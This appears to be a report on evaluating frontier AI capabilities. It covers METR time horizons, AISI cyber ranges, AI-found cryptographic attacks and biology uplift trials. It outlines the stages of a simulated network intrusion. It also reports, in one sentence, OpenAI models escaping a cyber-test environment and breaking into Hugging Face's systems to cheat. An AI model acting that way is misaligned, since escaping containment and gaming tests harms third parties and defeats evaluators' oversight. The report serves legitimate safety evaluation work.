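*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares profiling a model with measuring a high jumper. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, but we can't predict much from her clearing 85% of her attempts unless we know the heights. To predict success on tasks that need several abilities, a profile also needs a rule for combining them.

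For each ability a task needs, Prunty and colleagues' method subtracts the task's demand from the model's capability to get a margin. It then combines the margins and converts the result into a probability of success, using the same kind of curve as item response theory. Suppose an attack needs skill at exploiting flaws, where the model's margin is +4, and planning, where its margin is −2. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the combined margin is the average, +1, and the chance of success is 73%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the combined margin is −2 and the chance is 12%. The method uses a compromise closer to the second rule, which would give about 21% here (leaving out a constant that the method also estimates).

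The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the measured abilities. Prunty and colleagues chose theirs because it best recovered the known abilities of 20 simulated agents, but the simulation assumed that abilities combine according to that rule. They leave open whether real tasks follow it.

In tests of six Google and OpenAI models, all were stronger in language and factual memory than in planning and reasoning about objects. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and combining information, so a knowledge test would have understated its lead. However, the tests used only text and gave the models no outside tools or memory, so an agent with good software might have different strengths and weaknesses.

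Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 workers which abilities mattered most in their jobs, and combined the answers with the profiles to rate how well each model suited each activity. These ratings can rank models, but they aren't probabilities of success, because the workers rated how important an ability was, not how much of it a task required. Zhou and colleagues have better support for their predictions, which they checked against real results on held-out tasks.

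### Office training that improved programming

Demand profiles are based on the assumption that different tasks can draw on the same ability. If so, training on one kind of work should sometimes improve performance on another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and scheduling, none of which involved software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark from which OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

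The model was first trained on 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then practised the tasks itself and received a reward for each requirement it met. On 40 office tasks held back for testing, its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5%. It also improved by 9.6 and 3.5 percentage points on two outside tests of tool use.

Ritchie and colleagues think the model already knew enough programming and learned to manage long tasks better. After training, it ran formal software tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less of what it had already seen and added about a quarter as many lines of code. In one task, both the original and trained models moved some functions to a new place. The original model checked that the functions worked there, while the trained one also searched for other code that still used the old versions.

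The average gain of 5.8 points combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. The trained model solved 77 programming tasks that the original had failed. Since the net gain on 731 tasks was only about 42, it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, the 112 changes should have split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would be very unlikely. The improvement is probably real, but it doesn't mean that the trained model will do better on any particular task.

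The cause of the improvement is less clear. Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once and didn't compare training on office tasks with the same amount of programming practice or with training on shorter tasks. The model may have become more persistent or better at following instructions. Any of these explanations would matter for safety, because an intrusion also requires an agent to keep track of what it has found and check its work. A developer who tests a model's hacking ability and then trains it further on harmless office work should retest that ability.

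### An attack that nobody had published

The strongest evidence that a skill extends beyond known tasks is a result that nobody had achieved before. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method for checking that a message is genuine) designed to resist attacks from quantum computers. HAWK's designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had already survived two years of expert review in a US standards competition.

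HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make it possible to attack such a scheme, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found one and used it to build a working attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

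The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly advised on organising the project. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work, so the project might have failed if the first copy had worked alone. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

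The model couldn't have memorised an attack that nobody had found. It relied on published mathematics, but so would a human expert. The result shows that the model, with this set-up and budget, could make a discovery that specialists had missed.

We can't tell from the HAWK result how often the model would succeed against another scheme. Even if HAWK had been the only target and this the only attempt, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be 5%, because a model with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding the first time. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets it tried or how many failed. The $100,000 is therefore the cost of one successful project, and the average cost per success could be much higher.

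Anthropic's other main result shows how much such a rate could depend on how the model is prompted. The company asked the model to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model answered that this was impossible and did little work on the problem. After a few messages telling it to look for something new and difficult, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure.

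#### From one discovery to a rate

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing denominator, the number of schemes attempted, for a wider set of schemes. It tests five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them from past US standards competitions. To break a scheme, a model must submit a program that wins a precisely defined attack game. The grader reruns the program with fresh random values, so it is hard to pass with a plausible but wrong argument.

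Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. Claude Mythos 5, an updated version of the model that attacked HAWK, broke 42 of them, or 86%, and the weakest of the five models broke 32. The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, fewer than one in ten.

Memory could explain part of that difference, but the schemes without a known attack are also harder, and many may be impossible to break in practice. No one knows how many of the 142 can be broken, so a rate below 10% could be a small or a large share of those that can. The budgets were also modest compared with the $100,000 Anthropic spent on HAWK. Fluri and colleagues found that models that failed on the already broken schemes had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of budget before turning it into working code.

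They also read the records of successful attacks to check whether models had recalled the published attacks or rediscovered them, and found that models often took a different route from the published one. Two models independently recovered the full secret key of the SpoC scheme, using a flaw that the researchers believe was previously unknown. The benchmark therefore provides both a success rate and some evidence of original work. The HAWK result alone would refute the claim that models can't find new weaknesses in cryptography, but a standards body estimating how many of its candidate schemes are at risk needs the rate.

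### Repeated runs, new wording and changed surroundings

A skill may also fail to carry over to a slightly different version of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one for general assistant tasks and one for customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail in a fifth of cases, and changed details such as date formats and the names of tool settings.

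They score a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it passes, and then average the scores over the tasks. A task that the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. The invented company's model would score 0.90, mostly because it fails thirty exercises every time. On the ten exercises it can solve, it would score only 0.62. A high consistency score therefore indicates skill only if the success rate is also high.

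All 15 models had low consistency and often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent. The study used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark and didn't include the GPT-6 models, so newer agents may do better.

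Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt some models' performance much more than others'. Tool failures and changed formats made little difference to most models. This is some evidence that agents can cope with a new environment, but the changes, such as different date formats, were mild compared with the differences between a practice hospital network and a real one.

Huang and colleagues found much larger effects when they changed what a model could see. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon noticed every moving object in 50 observations from a fixed camera, but missed 26 and 37 of them, respectively, when the camera's view changed a lot. A weaker Qwen model missed all 50 under both conditions, so its unchanged score is not evidence of robustness. Models can also recover from an error without finishing the task. In one set of robot tasks, 65 attempts ran into a coding error. Of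 these, 62 later ran code without an error, but only three completed the task.

If a model succeeds only with certain wordings of a request, that offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. Suppose a model finds a flaw with one of five wordings and fails with the other four. An evaluator who picks one wording at random has an 80% chance of recording a failure, while an attacker who tries all five will succeed.

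Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness by dividing a model's accuracy after a change, such as rewording the task, by its accuracy before, and cap the result at 1. A model that does better after rewording therefore gets the same score as one that the rewording didn't affect. The cap makes sense for a business that wants to know how far performance might fall, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities should report increases as well, because an attacker will keep whichever wording works best.

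## Planning depth and the length of tasks

The forty exercises in the invented test each take only a few actions. An attack on a real hospital network would take many more, and most would depend on earlier ones, because the attacker needs access to one machine to find the passwords for the next. A model may be good at every kind of step and still fail to complete such a long sequence.

Small chances of failure at each step compound over a long task. If an intrusion has 32 steps, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish 0.95^32, or 19%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%. A model could improve from 95% to 99% by noticing and repairing four out of every five mistakes, without getting any better at avoiding them. A test of single actions wouldn't show this improvement, because each run ends before the model can correct anything.

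Such a test also hides large differences between very accurate models. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

A model's ability to finish a long chain of steps affects who could use it to do harm. An experienced intruder can take over when the model gets stuck, but the programmer in the invented test has no security training, so the attack stops unless the model can choose each next step and handle unexpected problems until the end.

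A pass-or-fail score doesn't show where a failed attack stopped, or why. One model may start with a hopeless plan, while another follows a good plan for 31 steps and then gets one command wrong. Both score zero, but a slightly better tool might be enough for the second to succeed. Irregular uses the CyScenarioBench suite to test whole attacks, including planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the suite was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these averages don't show which of those skills improved.

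### How METR measures a time horizon

The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled humans, rather than by the number of steps. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

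METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

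Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the test. About four people typically attempted each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, an AI agent attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. Software grades each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's probability of success, P, from the task's human time, t:

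P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses two numbers for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, METR sets P equal to p and solves for t:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

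A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker most on the tasks with mixed results.

### What the 50% horizon leaves open

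METR estimated h at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. If we assume β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 289 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 29 minutes. The 99% horizon is 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.6), or about 0.14 minutes (8 seconds).

A different curve with the same h gives very different answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. One reason to expect this is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and h is the half-life:

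P = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon is now 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or 93 minutes, and the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes.

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 80% | 29 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 10% | 188 hours | 16 hours |

The 50% figure therefore doesn't determine how reliable a model is on shorter tasks or how often it succeeds on longer ones. Success on longer tasks may matter more for safety, because an attacker who can easily retry might accept a 10% success rate. One curve falls to 10% at tasks that take humans 16 hours, and the other at 188 hours, which is more than a month of work. METR's longest tasks take less than 30 hours, so the 188-hour figure is a long extrapolation.

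In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. That range falls between the ratio of about three predicted by a constant chance of failure and the ratio of ten given by METR's curve with β at 0.6. On METR's curve, ratios of four and six correspond to β values of 1 and about 0.77.

#### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the rate falls as a task goes on. That would be worrying, because an agent that got through the early part of an attack would become less likely to fail in each further hour.

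Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve can't support this conclusion, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of staying on course through each hour of human time in easy tasks and a 50% chance in hard ones. If half the tasks of every length are easy, the model completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though it stays constant within each task.

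Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. With a constant failure rate, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as likely as completing one four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, so the results of repeated runs were more alike than a constant rate predicts.

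One explanation is that the failure rate rises during a task, and another is that human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao's analysis favours a rising rate for five frontier models in the first version of METR's data, but it depends on strong assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In version 1.1, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

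### How much weight a horizon can bear

In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. At those ratios, a 289-minute software horizon would shrink to between three and seven minutes, so software horizons are a poor predictor of performance on an attack that requires clicking through unfamiliar programs.

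METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa pointed out that none of the tasks includes ongoing interaction with a person, so a three-year horizon would be ambiguous. It might mean that the AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone.

Very high reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and that far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

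Kwa still defended the trend. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon barely changes the estimated long-run rate of progress, which was then one doubling every six or seven months. This is a good reason to use time horizons for forecasting. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that model, and Kwa considered any one model's exact horizon much less important than the trend.

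#### Choices that move the number

In a research note for METR, Barry (2026) analysed the same results using other reasonable methods, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry also found that, with the standard curve, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When he changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing its occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

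The choice of tasks mattered even more. When Barry used only METR's private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from excluding the five public tasks in the RE-Bench collection, where the model's high scores seemed legitimate. Human completion times are noisy too, since only about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

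The pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) similarly found, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

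Nguyen and Fithian questioned the time scale itself by estimating how hard each task was for AI and comparing this with how long it took humans. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but tasks that took humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A framework that set a capability threshold in minutes could be triggered by a small improvement in one part of the scale and miss a large one in another.

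Other critics object to what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against that inference, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and suit someone new to a project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR horizons extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR did not measure these horizons directly, so the gap partly reflects the extrapolation. Intrusions, unlike most research work, also have a fairly clear goal, so Naam's ratios may not apply to them.

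#### Measurements above 16 hours

The tests have also become too short for the best models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so the 50% point depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A measured horizon above 16 hours is better evidence that a model can do long software tasks than of how long those tasks can be.

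METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models kept improving quickly on work that software can check but were weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

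AISI applies the same method to cybersecurity, at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Newer models then outpaced the earlier projections. That estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so it applies to an attacker with a modest budget.

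### Whether a long task needs a deep plan

A task can take people a long time without requiring much planning depth. METR excludes the most obvious cases. For example, it counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only given the earlier ones.

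The time a person takes to complete a task includes reading, typing and searching for facts, some of which an AI can do almost instantly. Two four-hour tasks may therefore have very different planning depths, with one consisting of a long routine and the other of a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an example of a long routine. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, but a simple rule gives every move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, or about 290 hours for a person making one move a second. They supplied the rule, gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, and used votes between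 copies to remove errors. The result shows that good software can keep a model accurate for over a million steps, but the model didn't have to devise the plan.

#### Puzzles that separate length from depth

The number of moves a puzzle takes can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models on several puzzles of adjustable size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, in which the player must ferry people across in a small boat without leaving forbidden combinations on either bank. The river-crossing puzzle has no equally simple rule for solving it, and the model may also have seen fewer examples of it in training.

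The same study reported that every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles became large enough. Critics replied that writing out every move of the largest Hanoi puzzles would have exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A model that can write a short program to solve a puzzle may understand the puzzle and still fail a test that requires it to write out thousands of moves. Cyber agents normally have a command line, so a test that forbids programs would understate their abilities.

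Another approach keeps the planning problem the same but disguises its wording. In Blocksworld, a standard set of problems, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules but gives the actions unrelated names such as "attack" and "feast". Anyone who relies on the structure of the problem should find a plan in either version, although the odd names may also slow people down.

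Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University tested OpenAI's o1-preview on both versions in 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones, so familiar wording helped it considerably. They then made ordinary problems that needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, and its score fell to about 24%, showing a limit on planning depth that was not visible in its score on short problems.

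Later models have done much better. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave models problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a respected program built only for planning. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models, but by less than earlier studies had found. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the planning tests by Huang and colleagues, but those tests varied the kind of task, not the depth of the plan, so they don't show how many steps ahead Astra can plan.

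#### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

A model can also fail to carry out a good plan. Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, one of the controlled studies that Zhao recommends as a more direct test. They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Many models became less accurate per step as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps.

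The older models' failure rate therefore rose as a task went on. Extrapolating from their short runs would have overestimated their performance on long ones. For an agent that reasons and checks its work, the same extrapolation might be much more accurate, or even too low.

Evaluators could use both kinds of control in a dangerous-capability test. They could build practice networks that need 5, 10 or 20 dependent steps, with the same few kinds of flaw in each. A model that gets 95% of single steps right should complete ten in a row about 60% of the time. An actual rate of 20% would mean that the difficulty lies in linking the steps, while 80% would suggest that the model recovers from errors. Renaming the machines, so that the one holding backups is no longer called "backup", would show whether the model works out the network's structure or guesses it from labels. These results can't show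 whether a model chose its last step before its first, because that depends on the model's internal computation.

### Attacks scored step by step

AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack than puzzles are. AISI describes them as simulated networks, built by experts, with machines, services and flaws arranged in a chain that starts when the attacker first gets into the network. The 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts was on a range called The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that the attacker must first explore the network and exploit a website, then steal passwords, move between machines, take apart a program to find out how it works, tamper with the company's software-building system, and finally copy out the company's data.

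According to AISI, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts stopped after about 18 steps on average.

These numbers also allow a rough check on whether every step was equally risky. To have a 30% chance of finishing 32 equally risky steps, a model must get each one right 96.3% of the time. It would then complete about 18 steps per attempt on average, including the attempts that finish all 32. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures came later than they would if every step were equally risky. Ten runs are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the account in TechInformed, which also reports that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

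Averages are also hard to compare because the steps are unequal. In a later evaluation, Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap between steps 17 and 28.5 may reflect a much larger difference in skill than the equally long gap between steps 5 and 16.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack at least once, which readers could not tell from its average. Evaluators should therefore publish how far every run got, along with the number of complete attacks.

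A step score also depends on a known route. On The Last Ones, the designers placed the flaws and could list the checkpoints in advance. An agent that found a shortcut might reach the goal but miss several checkpoints, and one that explored a promising but unplanned route might get no credit.

#### The December 2026 result

Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run, had no planted route. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. To find their own way through, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Solving Zero Energy is much better evidence of planning than solving a range where someone arranged the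 steps in advance.

Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate can't be used to rank them, but time and cost can. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A perfect record in 12 runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain, since a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

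The attack was easier than it would be for an ordinary user facing a guarded network because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. This error shortened the attack chain by an unknown amount, so the result is weaker evidence about the early steps of an intrusion than about the later ones.

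The lack of defenders matters most for planning. The long-term planning that worried Shevlane and colleagues involves little trial and error, but on Zero Energy the models could experiment for many hours, and nobody locked them out after a failed attempt. The models showed that they could keep working toward a goal through a long, unfamiliar attack and recover when something didn't work. To find out whether they could also plan carefully enough that few steps fail, AISI would have to run the range again with defenders who respond to each mistake.

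## From test tasks to harm in the world

Capability tests usually leave out more than defenders. Suppose the invented company's model could break into a real hospital network. The programmer using it would still have to decide what it should do there and notice its mistakes, while the hospital's staff disconnected machines and restored backups. To profit from the attack, the programmer would also have to collect a ransom without getting caught by the police. An attack with a pathogen would also need materials, laboratory equipment and weeks of practical work.

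Some evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had.

### The same model in different hands

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker to someone who needs a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A state or a trained biologist starts with many more rungs than a novice. A model can add some of the missing rungs, for instance by explaining a procedure, but it can't supply a laboratory or enriched uranium.

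The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters for a weapon that an attacker must first plan and then make. The chance of success is the chance of producing a workable plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out.

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 25% × 5% = 1.25% | 5 | 1 point |
| Expert | 90% × 60% = 54% | 95% × 70% = 66.5% | 1.2 | 12.5 points |
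| State programme | 99% × 95% = 94% | 99% × 96% = 95% | 1.01 | 1 point |

The novice has by far the largest relative gain, but the expert gains the most percentage points. If every attacker makes one attempt, the model adds more successes among novices than among experts only when novices outnumber experts by more than 12.5 to 1. The state gains little because it would probably have succeeded anyway, though a model might still save it time or help it hide the work.

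The number of steps between passing a test and causing harm also varies by field. In cybersecurity it can be very small, because the whole attack happens on computers. CSIS describes how OpenAI models taking a cyber test in July 2026 escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. Nobody had to supply materials or do any physical work.

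Biology has more barriers between completing a test task and causing harm. CSIS also describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. This is good evidence that AI can help a well-equipped team, but the project needed expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it is poor evidence that AI could help a novice do the same.

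### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with roughly the skills of the attacker they are worried about and randomly decide who may use a model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more skilled than the other, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The control group should have search engines and other ordinary tools, because an attacker would have them too. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the model would include help that anyone could get from a web search.

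Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the model by itself, to find out whether the person contributes anything. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But in a small trial, one person's success could trigger the warning. If none of 76 people succeeded without a model and one of 77 succeeded with it, U would be infinite, but the true success rate without the model could still be as high as 3.9%.

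Vaccaro and colleagues also want to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural research, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore rather than assume it is.

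Few trials have come close to this standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2024 study with 15 teams found no significant uplift. Two laboratory studies had only eight and ten participants. Another trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The studies measured such different things that averaging their results would make little sense.

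### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five tasks together resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose materials that couldn't produce anything dangerous.

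The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, chat and all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Nobody received a protocol, instructions for the equipment or a list of the right supplies.

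Each task had a fixed standard for completion, and the people who checked the samples didn't know which participants had used a model. To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to complete three tasks: keeping human cells healthy through three rounds of growth, assembling two pieces of DNA without errors, and producing enough of a harmless virus. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked.

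Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
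| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so no single row is strong evidence that models helped. The strongest evidence of an effect is for growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, so this comparison loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

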